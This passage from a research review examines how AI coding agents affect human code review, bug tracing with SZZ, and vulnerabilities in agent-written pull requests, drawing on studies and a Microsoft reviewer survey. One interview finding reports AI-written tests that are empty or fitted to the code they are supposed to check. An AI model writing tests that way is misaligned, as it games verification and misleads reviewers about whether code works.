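Maintenance problems would take longer to appear than any of these. An earlier study by He and others found that when open-source projects adopted Cursor, work sped up at first but the code became more complicated in the long run. By contrast, a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues found that developers had no more trouble extending code others had written with AI's help than code written without it. Neither study covered code that a company had merged without human review.

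### Review coverage in public AI projects

A company with a public target and unlimited tools may not be typical. Bodkin and colleagues counted human reviews in the public GitHub projects of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents had left any trace in these projects, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a merged PR as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

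The researchers identified AI use from traces that agents leave, such as a line crediting Claude as co-author or a branch name that begins with the name of a tool. About 17% of PRs had such traces by spring 2026, but the true share must be higher because many tools leave none. Among regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose to 3.0 times its early 2024 level for those with traces and 2.3 times for those without. Some of the PRs that the study counts as non-AI were therefore probably AI-written.

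Pull requests with traces of AI got a human review less often than the rest. The monthly gap ranged from 1 to 18 percentage points, with a median of 8.1. In June 2026, 71% of pull requests with traces of AI got a human review, compared with 79% of the rest.

The gap nearly disappears when the researchers calculate a review rate for each project and then average the rates, giving more weight to projects with more core contributors. The June figure was then about 78% for both kinds of PR. The simplest explanation is that some projects submit many AI-written PRs and review few PRs of any kind. For example, a large project might review 80% of its PRs and a small one 20%. If the small project produces a third of all AI-written PRs but few of the others, AI-written PRs will have a much lower review rate overall, even though neither project treats them differently. This fits the company records,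 where an AI label made no difference to whether a PR got a human review.

Coverage was lowest for PRs from what the researchers call fleet operators, the 42 accounts that merged at least 300 PRs in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' PRs in early 2024 but 20% in June 2026. Over the same period, the accounts' share of all merged PRs rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. The researchers defined fleet operators by volume alone and did not check whether AI wrote their code, though it seems unlikely that one person could write 300 PRs in three months without a good deal of automation.

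Summing the monthly counts for all three groups shows that the share of merged PRs with human review fell from 76% in early 2024 to 69% in spring 2026. The number merged without human review rose from about 12,000 a quarter to 45,500. But the set of projects had also grown. In the 332 repositories active in every quarter studied, the share with human review was about 76% at the start and 78% at the end.

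Established public projects therefore kept reviewing about as large a share of their changes as before. The fall in overall coverage came from newer or less steadily active projects, many of which may never have had much of a review process. The company that He and colleagues studied looks different from the established projects because it cut human review in an existing organisation within about a year.

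### Do fewer comments per line mean less attention?

Coverage can hold steady while reviewers look less closely, so Bodkin and colleagues also counted the comments people left on specific lines. In early 2024, reviewers wrote 3.96 such comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 1.82 (46% of the earlier level) for PRs without traces of AI and 1.44 (36%) for PRs with them. The researchers regard the drop as a sign of reduced attention, but warn that it doesn't prove people understand the code less well.

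The number of comments per line can fall because reviewers comment less or because PRs contain more lines. Readers can use the study's monthly tables to distinguish these causes.

| Merged PRs that a person reviewed | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI traces | June 2026, AI traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per kLOC | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per PR | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per PR | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

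Most of the drop came from larger PRs. If reviewers in June 2026 had written as many comments per PR as they did in 2024, the rate for PRs without AI traces would still have fallen from 3.96 to 2.4. Comments per PR fell by about a quarter, which accounts for the rest. Reviewers wrote as many comments on a PR with AI traces as on one without, so the AI rate is lower only because those PRs were longer.

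Line count is also a poor measure of how much reviewers had to read. The study capped each PR at 20,000 lines but did not exclude files that a program had generated. If 100 PRs of 200 lines each draw 145 comments, the rate is 7.25 per kLOC. Adding one PR with 20,000 lines of generated test data, which the reviewer rightly skims, halves the rate to about 3.6, even though nobody has read anything less carefully. Agents make such files easier to produce and tend to write longer code for the same job.

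Comments could also have become rarer for harmless reasons. Automatic tools now catch many small mistakes before a person looks, and some reviewers may ask an agent for a fix instead of writing a comment. The study didn't count remarks in review summaries. It also can't show whether the comments that disappeared were about bugs or variable names.

Still, the larger PRs are a reason for concern. Reviewers in 2026 wrote slightly fewer comments on PRs that were about 65% longer, which is consistent with spending about the same amount of time on each PR as before. Baum's participants read larger changes faster and found a smaller share of the defects in them. If reviewers of these AI projects behave similarly, each line gets less attention and more defects get through, even if the reviewers are no more careless than before.

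Settling the question would require records of how long reviewers spent reading each change, which neither study has. The times that He and colleagues measured are intervals between logged events, so they include nights, meetings and waiting for the author to reply.

### From code written to software released

If reviewers were the main obstacle, AI tools should raise output much more before review than after it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much the tools raised output at successive stages of software production for more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a less reliable comparison because many of them were probably using AI without leaving a public trace.

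The table gives the estimated increase in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after a developer adopted a tool. The agents here work alongside the developer, who supervises them as they go.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete tools | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files touched | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| PRs opened | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
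| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Developers with supervised agents changed more than eight times as many lines but published only 20% more releases, the numbered versions that a project's users can install. Adding the effects of autocomplete and unsupervised agents brings the increase to 180% for commits and 30% for releases. The researchers also found that the number of new apps grew on four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but people's total use of new apps did not.

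Adopting a tool often coincides with a burst of work, which could inflate these estimates. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Commits rose by 23% in the long run after developers adopted Docker, compared with 109% for supervised agents. Such bursts may explain part of the gain from AI, but probably not most of it.

Their explanation is that human work at later stages, such as reviewing code and preparing a release, limits the gains from earlier ones. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At an elasticity of zero, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra flour doesn't help a bakery whose ovens are already full. The researchers' figures are consistent with an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of each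 stage and the human effort at the next, which means that extra output can make up for only a little of a shortage of human effort.

In their model, if output at one stage grows by a factor A while human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity, and θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when its input from the previous stage rises by 1%. With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and ten times as much raises it by 26%, which is about the most that any amount of additional code could add. If σ were 1, output would rise by 41% and 216% instead. For simplicity, the model holds people's effort at the later stages fixed, although in practice a developer who saves time on writing code can spend some of it on reviewing.

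The pattern is good evidence that more code doesn't bring a matching increase in software, but much weaker evidence that code review is the cause. The largest drop in the table, from 741% for lines changed to 65% for PRs opened, comes before colleagues review the code. Longer code for the same job would explain some of that drop, and so would the time developers spend checking an agent's work before they submit it. Review by colleagues can only help explain the smaller drop from 65% to 20%.

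Releases are also an imperfect measure of finished work. A team that publishes a new version every two weeks will publish the same number however many PRs go into each one. The researchers had to base the estimate on the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before adopting a tool. Results varied by tool, from 29% for Claude Code to almost nothing for OpenAI's Codex. Many public projects have only one active developer, so they have no reviewer who could delay the work.

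Demirer and colleagues' model assumes that code an agent has written is worth nothing until a person has reviewed it, unless the agent needs no review at all. Records from the company with the twofold target call this into question, because nearly a third of its PRs went without human review and the merge rate hardly changed. The researchers also treat the amount of AI output that one hour of review can clear as a measure of the AI's quality. But a company can clear more code per hour by reading less of it, and in the model this would look just like an improvement in the agents. If later records show releases catching up with the amount of code written, the agents may have become good enough to need less checking, or people may simply be checking less.

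## Bugs and vulnerabilities traced back to changes that passed review

Review logs show how much attention a change received, but not whether it contained a bug. Tracing later bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs gives a partial count of the bugs that passed review. Yang and colleagues used this kind of tracing to build their test of automated reviewers.

### From a fix to the change behind it

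The standard tracing method is SZZ, named after Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller, who published it in 2005. It works on a project's history of commits. A commit is a recorded set of edits, and a PR contains one or more of them. The method has four steps:

1. Find a commit that fixed a bug, usually by searching commit messages for words such as "fix" or "crash".
2. List the lines that the fix altered or deleted.
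3. Look up the commit that last touched each of those lines before the fix. Git, the most widely used version control system, has a command called `blame` for this.
4. Label those commits as bug-inducing, and find the PRs they came from.

For example, suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more.

| Month | What the PR did | The line afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| March | Added free delivery, but wrongly excluded orders of exactly $50 | `if total > 50:` |
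| June | Renamed a variable to make the code clearer | `if order_total > 50:` |
| September | Fixed the bug | `if order_total >= 50:` |

The September fix altered one line, and the June PR was the last to touch it. SZZ therefore traces the bug to the June PR, even though its renaming didn't change what the program does. If a person wrote the March code and an agent did the renaming, the person's bug counts against the agent.

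More careful versions of SZZ try to skip such harmless edits. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) collects earlier measurements of how often this and other errors occur. Refactorings, which restructure code without changing its behaviour, made up 6.5% of the lines that SZZ flagged. Up to 15% of bug fixes also contained unrelated edits, which lead SZZ to trace lines that had nothing to do with the bug. Changing the algorithm that works out which lines differ between two versions altered the output for 6% to 13% of fixes.

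Basic SZZ also can't trace a fix that only adds lines. For example, if an invoice page doesn't check that the user is allowed to see the invoice, the fix inserts the missing check without modifying or deleting any existing lines, so there are no lines to trace. Many vulnerabilities are missing checks of this kind, so tracing probably misses a larger share of vulnerabilities than of ordinary bugs.

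*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) uses PyDriller's implementation of SZZ and cites a test of its accuracy. In that test, only 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced a bug, and it found 67% of the bug-introducing commits.

Newer tracers use AI models and do better. Researchers usually score tracers by F1, which combines the two percentages into a number between 0 and 1. PyDriller scored 0.49. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026), an agent that searched candidate commits for telltale words scored 0.81 on the Linux kernel and 0.65 on Apache foundation projects. For a bug involving a call to a function named `fsleep`, for instance, it searched for that name and found the commit that had added the call. *AgentSZZ* (2026) describes a similar tracer. It improved less on the Apache projects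 because bugs there often had more than one source and it tended to name only one. Each project has its own test set, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

### Three claims that people run together

The statement that AI-written code is buggier can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| AI-written code contains more defects when written | Defects counted before review |
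| More defects pass review per change | Defects found after the merge, divided by the number of merged changes or lines |
| More defects pass review in total | All the defects found after the merge, in a team or project whose output is also changing |

Agents can write code with fewer defects per change than people do, and more defects can still escape review. Suppose people write 1,000 changes containing 100 defects, or 10 per hundred changes, and reviewers find half. Then 50 defects escape, or 5 per hundred changes. Now suppose agents write 3,000 changes containing 240 defects, or 8 per hundred, but reviewers have less time for each change and find only 30% of the defects. Then 168 defects escape, which is 5.6 per hundred changes and more than three times as many in total.

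Most research on bugs in AI-written code concerns defects present when the code is written. Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026) reviewed 126 studies in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* and found widespread bugs, most often errors in what the code does or in its stability. In one experiment they cite, about 40% of the code that GitHub Copilot generated contained vulnerabilities. The experimenters had chosen tasks in which insecure code was a particular risk, and Copilot was then an autocomplete tool. Nobody reviewed the code as a team would before merging it, so the figure doesn't show how many vulnerabilities a reviewer would have let through.

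The often-quoted figure that AI-written code has 1.7 times as many issues counts problems flagged in PRs, which developers could still fix before merging, rather than defects that escaped review. In December 2025 CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, reported that its tool had flagged 10.83 issues per PR in 320 PRs written with AI, compared with 6.45 in 150 PRs that the company classed as human-only. The issues include confusing names and poor formatting as well as bugs, and the tool can be wrong. Longer PRs would also draw more comments without being worse line for line.

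### Do more defects escape from agents' changes?

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared merged PRs by agents and people in popular Python projects on GitHub. They started from AIDev, a public dataset of PRs by five coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor and Devin. They split each project's period of agent use into four equal parts and drew equal numbers of agent and human PRs from each part, for a total of 2,275 of each kind. They then used the SZZ algorithm to find out which PRs had introduced a bug.

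SZZ traced bugs to a smaller share of the agents' PRs than of the people's in every quarter, but the differences were small. The table gives the paper's p-values and its measure of effect size, Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1. Because the two groups are the same size, the gap between their bug-inducing rates cannot be larger than V.

| Quarter | p-value | Cramér's V | Largest possible gap |
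|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.560 | 0.015 | 1.5 percentage points |
| Second | 0.110 | 0.060 | 6.0 points |
| Third | 0.175 | 0.041 | 4.1 points |
| Fourth | 0.021 | 0.068 | 6.8 points |

Only the fourth-quarter difference is statistically significant, and it is weak evidence. If agents and people were equally likely to introduce bugs, at least one of four such tests would give a p-value of 0.021 or lower about 8% of the time.

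The share of agents' PRs that SZZ identified as introducing bugs also fell over time, mostly between the second and third quarters (p = 0.001, V = 0.109). Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that developers and reviewers had learned the agents' strengths and weaknesses, and that the agents had improved. Both are plausible, but the rate would tend to fall even if the code never improved, because later PRs had less time for anyone to find their bugs. The data were collected up to November 2025, so a bug merged in March had eight months to surface and one merged in October had a few weeks. Comparing agents with people in the same quarter is safer, because both groups' PRs had about the same amount of time for bugs to surface.

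Agents and people may also have done different work. Agents in the study worked mainly on documentation, dependency updates and tests, and corrections to documentation rarely break anything. The two groups were matched by project and quarter but not by task.

Tracing errors can also hide a real difference. Suppose 100 of 1,000 human PRs and 150 of 1,000 agent PRs introduced a bug, and SZZ finds 67% of them but also wrongly flags about 12% of the PRs that didn't introduce one. That error rate is roughly what a precision of 39% implies. SZZ would then flag about 172 human PRs and 200 agent PRs, so a true difference of 50% would appear as 16%. The study is therefore good evidence that agents' PRs weren't several times as buggy as people's, but it can't show that they were equally safe.

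*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from far more data, a census of 180 million repositories. For each of more than 60 million bug fixes, it checks whether an agent wrote the previous commit to the same file, a shortcut that avoids tracing individual lines. Each of the three agents compared had written that commit less often than its share of a project's commits would predict.

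The paper tested the shortcut against line-level SZZ on 357 cases, and the two agreed on whether a person or an AI was to blame in 99% of them. This offers limited reassurance, because the shortcut attributed only 2.0% of cases to an AI and SZZ attributed even fewer. Attributing every case to a person would therefore have matched SZZ at least 98% of the time.

The census also counts only fixes written by people. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found that people opened 27% of the fixes for agents' changes, compared with 89% of the fixes for changes by other people. Most fixes for an agent's change came from the same agent. If these shares are typical and agents and people introduced bugs at the same rate, the census method would find about a third as many bugs for agents.

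Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for fixes to merged agent and human PRs from popular AIDev projects. They searched for later PRs that merged within 30 days, were labelled as fixes and edited at least one of the same files. Two of the researchers judged a sample of 50 pairs, deciding whether the later PR repaired something the earlier one had introduced. They agreed on 45 and used these to develop instructions for an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the rest. When the second author checked 100 of the model's decisions, 90% of the fixes it had accepted were real.

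A possible fix followed 20.9% of agents' PRs, but a verified fix followed only 3.68% (74 of 2,012). For human PRs, the figures were 14.7% and 2.34% (95 of 4,063). Most later fixes to the same file were therefore unrelated to the earlier PR, which is another reason to distrust methods that rely on files alone.

Within the same projects, the odds that an agent's PR needed a verified fix were 1.62 times those of a human PR (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Agents' PRs needed about 1.3 more fixes per hundred merged. The researchers did not adjust for PR size in this test. They also counted only fixes submitted as PRs, not direct commits. If people correct their own mistakes with direct commits more often than agents do, the true gap is smaller.

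In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked every line added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026 and classified the purpose of the first later commit that changed or removed it. Overall, agents' lines were about as likely to be changed as people's, but bug-fixing commits changed agents' lines at a 51% higher rate (confidence interval 6% to 116%). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

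A line changed by a bug fix wasn't necessarily wrong, as the delivery example shows. But this study and the one by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues have different sources of error, and both found about one and a half times as many fixes for agents' work.

| Study | What counted as a defect | Agents compared with people | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | SZZ blamed the PR for a bug | Slightly fewer | SZZ blames many innocent PRs |
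| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | The commit came just before a person's bug fix in the same file | Fewer | Leaves out fixes by agents |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | A checked fix followed within 30 days | More (odds 1.62 times as high) | Misses slow fixes and direct commits |
| Xia and Miller | A bug-fixing commit changed the line | More (rate 1.51 times as high) | The changed line may not be the faulty one |

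The checked fixes seem the most trustworthy evidence, so agents' changes probably introduced somewhat more defects into the shared code than people's did in public projects in 2025. All four studies counted only defects that remained after review, per change or per line, so none can show whether the agents wrote worse code or reviewers checked it less.

### Why the verdict depends on the measurement

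Rahman and colleagues tested how far measurement choices could explain this kind of disagreement. They examined 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged PRs to see whether people and agents later modified agents' lines sooner than human lines, and ran this comparison in 88 defensible ways. Modifications include new features as well as bug fixes, so the comparison measures how long code lasts rather than how buggy it is.

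Lines written by agents that work under close supervision, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than people's, and this result changed little with the method of analysis. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the method. When the researchers treated every line as a separate piece of evidence, Devin's code was modified sooner in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. When they allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together, this was true in only 3, no more than chance would produce. The first method can make a fluke look like a solid result because it counts one commit that rewrites a 5,000-line file as 5,000 separate events.

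A few very large changes can also determine the result. *Will It Survive?* (2026), the earlier study of the same code, found that agents' lines lasted longer when each PR was weighted equally, but found no significant difference when each line was weighted equally. Third-party code that developers had copied into their projects also distorted the comparison. It made up 34% of the human lines and under 4% of the agents' lines, and including it raised the share of human lines that were later modified from 30% to 50%.

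Keyword rules sometimes misclassified commits. In the earlier study, a rule that searched for "auth", as in authentication, also matched "Co-authored-by", which agents add to their commits. This nearly doubled the apparent difference between the kinds of work that agents' and people's code needed. Rahman and colleagues also compared the labels with people's judgements, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Keyword rules scored 0.38 and AI models scored about 0.7, roughly the level of agreement between two people.

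This matters for Xia and Miller's result, which relies on labelling commits as bug fixes. They used keyword rules, with an AI model for unclear cases, and their labels agreed very well with one researcher's on a sample of 100 commits. But when Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, the higher rate of corrective work depended on which classifier they used. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues identified bug fixes by keywords alone, so their result is at least as exposed to this problem.

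### Review depth and the size of the change

If light review lets more defects through, changes that later needed a fix should have received less review. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues tested this on the agents' PRs. With all projects pooled, the PRs that later needed a verified fix had spent slightly less time under review and had fewer items in their review record.

The pattern reversed within projects. Among PRs in the same project that touched the same number of files, those with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, and those with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds. Review time made no clear difference.

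Pooling projects can produce this reversal. Suppose one project discusses every PR at length and 2% of its PRs later need a fix, while another rarely comments and 8% do. Pooling the two makes discussion appear to prevent bugs. But within each project, reviewers comment most on the difficult PRs, which are the most likely to contain a bug that they miss. Neither result shows whether comments help or do harm, because PRs differ in difficulty and the two projects probably differ in many other ways.

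The number of commits may be the more useful signal. A PR that took ten commits has usually gone through several failed attempts, and a reviewer can see the commit count before deciding how closely to read. Neither this study nor Xia and Miller's reports how the risk of an escaped defect changes with the number of lines in a PR, so their results can't be used to test the 400-line rule.

Xia and Miller compared projects by how often they merged PRs without review. For each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed PRs, agents' lines were changed about 6% more often relative to people's lines in the same project. This fits the idea that review catches problems in agents' code, but the measure counts all changes, not only bug fixes. The result is only just statistically significant, and the six project characteristics they examined, including this one, together explained only 6% of the differences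 between projects.

### What happens to the total

Multiplying the verified fix rates by the growth in output gives a rough estimate of total fixes. At 2.34 fixes per hundred, 1,000 human PRs would need about 23 fixes. If a team's output then grew as much as it did at the company He and colleagues studied, the team would merge 3,100 PRs. If agents wrote all of those PRs, about 114 fixes would be needed at 3.68 per hundred. The human rate would give about 73, so more than half of the increase would come from volume alone. The flat revert rates at that company are compatible with a rise like this.

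This calculation combines rates from public projects with one company's growth, so it is only an illustration. Xia and Miller found some direct evidence that when the share of a project's code written by agents was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. If 20% of commits were corrective before, that would raise the figure to about 21%. The increase was almost the same for commits written by people, so agents weren't doing all of the additional fixing.

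The increase is small, but it is measured as a share of all commits, so total fixing would have risen more in a project whose number of commits also grew. Whether agents caused the increase can't be determined from the data, because a project that starts using agents during a busy period may have had more bugs anyway.

### The vulnerabilities that Chromium OS reviewers missed

Ordinary tracing studies include few vulnerabilities. The most informative study of how reviewers miss them, *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021), predates coding agents. It examined Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's Chromebook laptops. The project required every change to be reviewed.

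A case-control study compared 374 reviews in which reviewers had let a security defect through with 516 in which reviewers had found one. This design is common in medicine for rare diseases, where researchers compare the histories of people who have the disease and people who don't. All 890 changes contained a security defect, so differences between the groups relate to whether reviewers caught the defect, not to whether the code had one. The researchers assembled the two groups separately, so the share of reviews that found the defect (58%) is not a detection rate.

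The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted which group a review belonged to. Given one review of each kind, it would pick out the one that had missed the defect 91% of the time. Nine features of a review mattered, including these:

| Reviewers were more likely to find the defect when | Reviewers were more likely to miss it when |
|---|---|
| The review took longer | The change touched more directories |
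| The author and reviewer had often reviewed each other's code | The reviewer had done more reviews in total |
| The change was a bug fix | The file had more earlier commits |

The number of directories is the feature most relevant to large changes, because a reviewer has to understand each part of the project that a change touches. Agents can easily produce changes spread across many directories. The link with mutual reviews matches Microsoft's finding that reviewers made more useful comments on code they already knew.

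The link with review time is harder to interpret, because finding a defect lengthens a review. The reviewer has to explain the problem, the author has to fix it, and the reviewer has to look again. Reviews that caught the defect would therefore have taken longer than those that missed it, even if reviewers had read for equally long before reaching it. Requiring reviews to stay open for two days would not necessarily catch more defects.

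Surprisingly, prolific reviewers missed more. They may have been overloaded, or managers may have sent them the hardest code. Reviewers were also much better at spotting some types of security defect than others, which is consistent with the experiments in which many reviewers failed to find a vulnerability even after a warning.

No one has published a comparable study of changes by agents. One would be useful because agents affect several of these features at once. They can spread a change over more directories, and they have no history of reviewing their reviewers' code.

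### Security work by agents

Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined PRs that agents submitted to deal with security. They searched 33,596 agent PRs from AIDev for words such as "vulnerability", "injection" and "crash", then had an AI model discard those that weren't about security, which left 675. They ran Semgrep, a static analysis tool that looks for insecure patterns, on the code before and after each PR, and counted only the new warnings.

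Of the 675 PRs, 104 (15.4%) added at least one warning. The most common warning, at 36% of the total, was for a text-matching pattern that can take extremely long on certain inputs, which an attacker can use to freeze a program. The next most common were for code that could let an attacker run commands on the server (13%) and code that could expose files outside the intended folder (10%). One PR, which its reviewers rejected, produced 109 of the 853 warnings, so the totals are sensitive to a few bad PRs.

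Reviewers merged 52.4% of the 675 PRs, including many flawed ones, according to the paper. The 15.4% of submitted PRs that added a warning includes some that were never merged, so that figure mostly describes the code as first written. A warning also isn't a confirmed vulnerability. For example, the slow text-matching pattern is harmless if outsiders can't supply the text. Without a comparable set of human-written security fixes, we can't tell whether 15.4% is unusually high.

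Xia and Miller found that, per line of source code merged, agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many Semgrep security findings as people's, and 1.51 times as many of the most severe kind. Agents' commits also added 1.10 times as many dependencies with known vulnerabilities per line. These warnings reached the shared code, so they support the claim that more weaknesses get through per line, at least of the types that a scanner can recognise. A scanner could have reported most of them before the merge, which makes them among the easiest escaped defects to prevent.

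### Counting published vulnerabilities that AI introduced

A more direct measure is the number of confirmed vulnerabilities that came from AI-written code. Disclosed vulnerabilities usually receive an identifier in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). To attribute one to AI, researchers find the commit that fixed it, trace the altered lines back to an earlier commit as in SZZ, and check that commit for signs of AI use, such as a line that names Claude as co-author.

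The Vibe Security Radar, a project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, traces vulnerabilities in public databases to AI tools. By late March 2026 it had attributed 74 vulnerabilities to them, including 6 published in January, 15 in February and 35 in March. One of its researchers estimated that the true number was five to ten times as high.

The count is low partly because tracing depends on signatures, which not all tools leave. Claude Code signs its commits by default, and it accounted for most of the 74. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of Codex's commits had any marker, because Codex's commits appear under the developer's own account. Codex wrote about three-quarters of the merged agent PRs in the Python projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues examined. Researchers can often recognise these PRs by their branch names, but a method that looks only at commits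 would count almost all of them as human-written. It would also miss code that a developer pasted from a chatbot or accepted from an autocomplete tool.

The signature can also mislead in the other direction. Rahman and Shihab checked 325 merged PRs that AIDev attributes to agents and judged that people had made all the substantive changes in 6% of them and shared the work with agents in another 22%. A vulnerability in a jointly written PR might have come from a person or an agent.

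The count omits vulnerabilities that nobody has found and those that companies fix in private code without announcing them. Companies do most of their AI-assisted work in private code, so this gap could be large. Vulnerabilities also take time to find, so the code that agents merged this summer will add to the totals for years.

The rise from 6 to 35 a month is in the total, so it is weak evidence on whether AI-written code is more dangerous per change. The total would rise if developers merged more AI-written code of the same quality, if more tools signed their commits, or if people searched harder for vulnerabilities, which AI systems now help them do. To compute a rate, researchers would also need to know how much of the code in the affected projects AI had written, and the missing signatures make that hard to measure too.

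## What reviewers say in surveys and interviews

A log doesn't show whether a reviewer who approved a change without comment studied it or barely opened it, but researchers can ask. Reviewers know how much work they have, how tired they are and what they skip, so their answers are good evidence on those points. Their answers are much weaker evidence on missed defects, because reviewers rarely learn what they missed.

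### The Microsoft study

Newman and colleagues studied reviewers at a large software company. The paper doesn't name the company, but three of its four authors work at Microsoft and the fourth did the research as an intern there. They first interviewed 24 developers for about 50 minutes each, most of them chosen because they had commented on the most PRs in two large repositories. They then emailed a questionnaire to 28,130 people, randomly selected from those who had recently commented in the company's repositories. Between 29 July and 21 August 2026, 2,590 people (about 9%) gave usable answers, and about 6% finished it.

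The median respondent reported reviewing for 6 to 10 hours a week, two to three times as long as developers at Google in 2018. Only people who had worked as developers before AI-assisted authoring could say what had changed. Of the 825 in this group who answered a question about keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews, 56% found it harder than before and 22% found it easier. Between 242 and 317 people answered each question below, and the remainder in each row reported no change.

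| Since AI-assisted authoring | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| A change was too large or touched too many files | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than she wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code looked right but was wrong in a way that was hard to notice | 40% | 26% |
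| The PR lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The author's response didn't address the reviewer's comments | 24% | 31% |
| The description lacked context that the reviewer needed | 20% | 47% |

The percentages count the people who noticed a change and don't measure how big it was. For scale, 47% of respondents said the PRs they reviewed were too large at least half the time, and 35% said they were less thorough than they wanted to be at least half the time.

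Developers complained about review size before coding agents existed. In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026) cites a 2016 Microsoft survey of 911 developers in which it was among the top three challenges. Houck, who writes in the newsletter of DX, a company that measures developer productivity, also cites research in which developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review. That is under three hours of a 40-hour week, less than half of what the median respondent now reports.

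With a 9% response rate, the result depends on who chose to reply. If people whose reviewing had got worse were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, the true split among all the people invited would be about 39% harder and 31% easier on keeping up, and about 43% and 19% on over-large changes. The finding about size would still clearly hold, but the split on keeping up would be fairly close. The bias could also run the other way, because the busiest reviewers may have ignored the email.

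Respondents also had to remember what reviewing was like a year or more earlier, and those who dislike AI tools may remember it too fondly. Logs from another company, studied by He and colleagues, support the respondents' main points. The median PR there grew, and the share of PRs with a substantive review fell.

### Fatigue and a change of focus

Of the 322 people who answered questions about how reviewing had changed for them, 56% agreed that it drained them more than before and 24% disagreed. On patience and focus, 53% agreed that they had less for reviewing and 19% disagreed. One interviewee "no longer had patience to sit and read line by line".

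About 71% of respondents also agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as the design of a change and whether it solves the right problem, while 14% disagreed. Some interviewees said that AI tools fix many small mistakes before a person looks, which frees the reviewer to think about design. Others said they had too much to read and had to choose what to concentrate on.

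This shift toward reading for design could let more small, low-level logic errors through. When Bacchelli and Bird sorted review comments at Microsoft, the few that concerned defects were mainly about such errors. Reviewers who read for design will find fewer of them, so catching them depends more on tests and automated reviewers. The risk is lower for reviewers who shift because their tools are good than for those who shift because they are overwhelmed, but the survey question doesn't separate the two groups.

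Reviewers also get less out of reviewing than they used to. In the survey, 62% agreed that their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee felt like a go-between, passing comments to authors who passed them on to an AI model.

### Authors who can't explain their code

Reviewers have always relied on authors to answer questions about a change. Nearly half of the respondents said that authors now more often fail to do so. One interviewee said that when asked why they had done something, authors would reply that "AI just did this and I left it like that".

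Interviewees also described losing a shortcut, which was to read a PR less strictly if its author was experienced and usually wrote working code. That record is little evidence of a change's quality if an agent wrote the code and the author may not have read it. One interviewee now felt obliged to check every PR as closely as if an intern had written it. A reviewer with fixed hours can't check every PR that closely, but if she keeps trusting experienced authors as before, she may read an agent's code lightly because of its author's record with handwritten code.

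Authors became worse at explaining their changes, yet descriptions improved, probably because agents write the descriptions too. Agents also write tests readily, which may be why complaints about missing tests didn't rise. Some interviewees said that AI-written descriptions often left out why the author had made the change, and that AI-written tests could be empty or fitted to the code they were supposed to check. A clear description and a full set of tests are therefore less reliable signs of a careful author than they used to be.

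Interviewees complained that code authors ignored comments more, repeated mistakes and didn't respect reviewers' time, but survey responses showed a small improvement on all three. Newman and colleagues point out that the interviewees were mostly senior people with heavy review loads, and that many worked in old codebases where AI makes more mistakes. The survey better represents ordinary reviewers, but those with heavy loads approve a disproportionate share of the code.

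### Faster reviews and no shorter queue

About 78% of respondents said that using AI to review code had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. Similarly, 68% said it had made their reviews faster, and 11% said slower. The most common use, reported by 79% of those asked, was to understand a PR and decide where to look.

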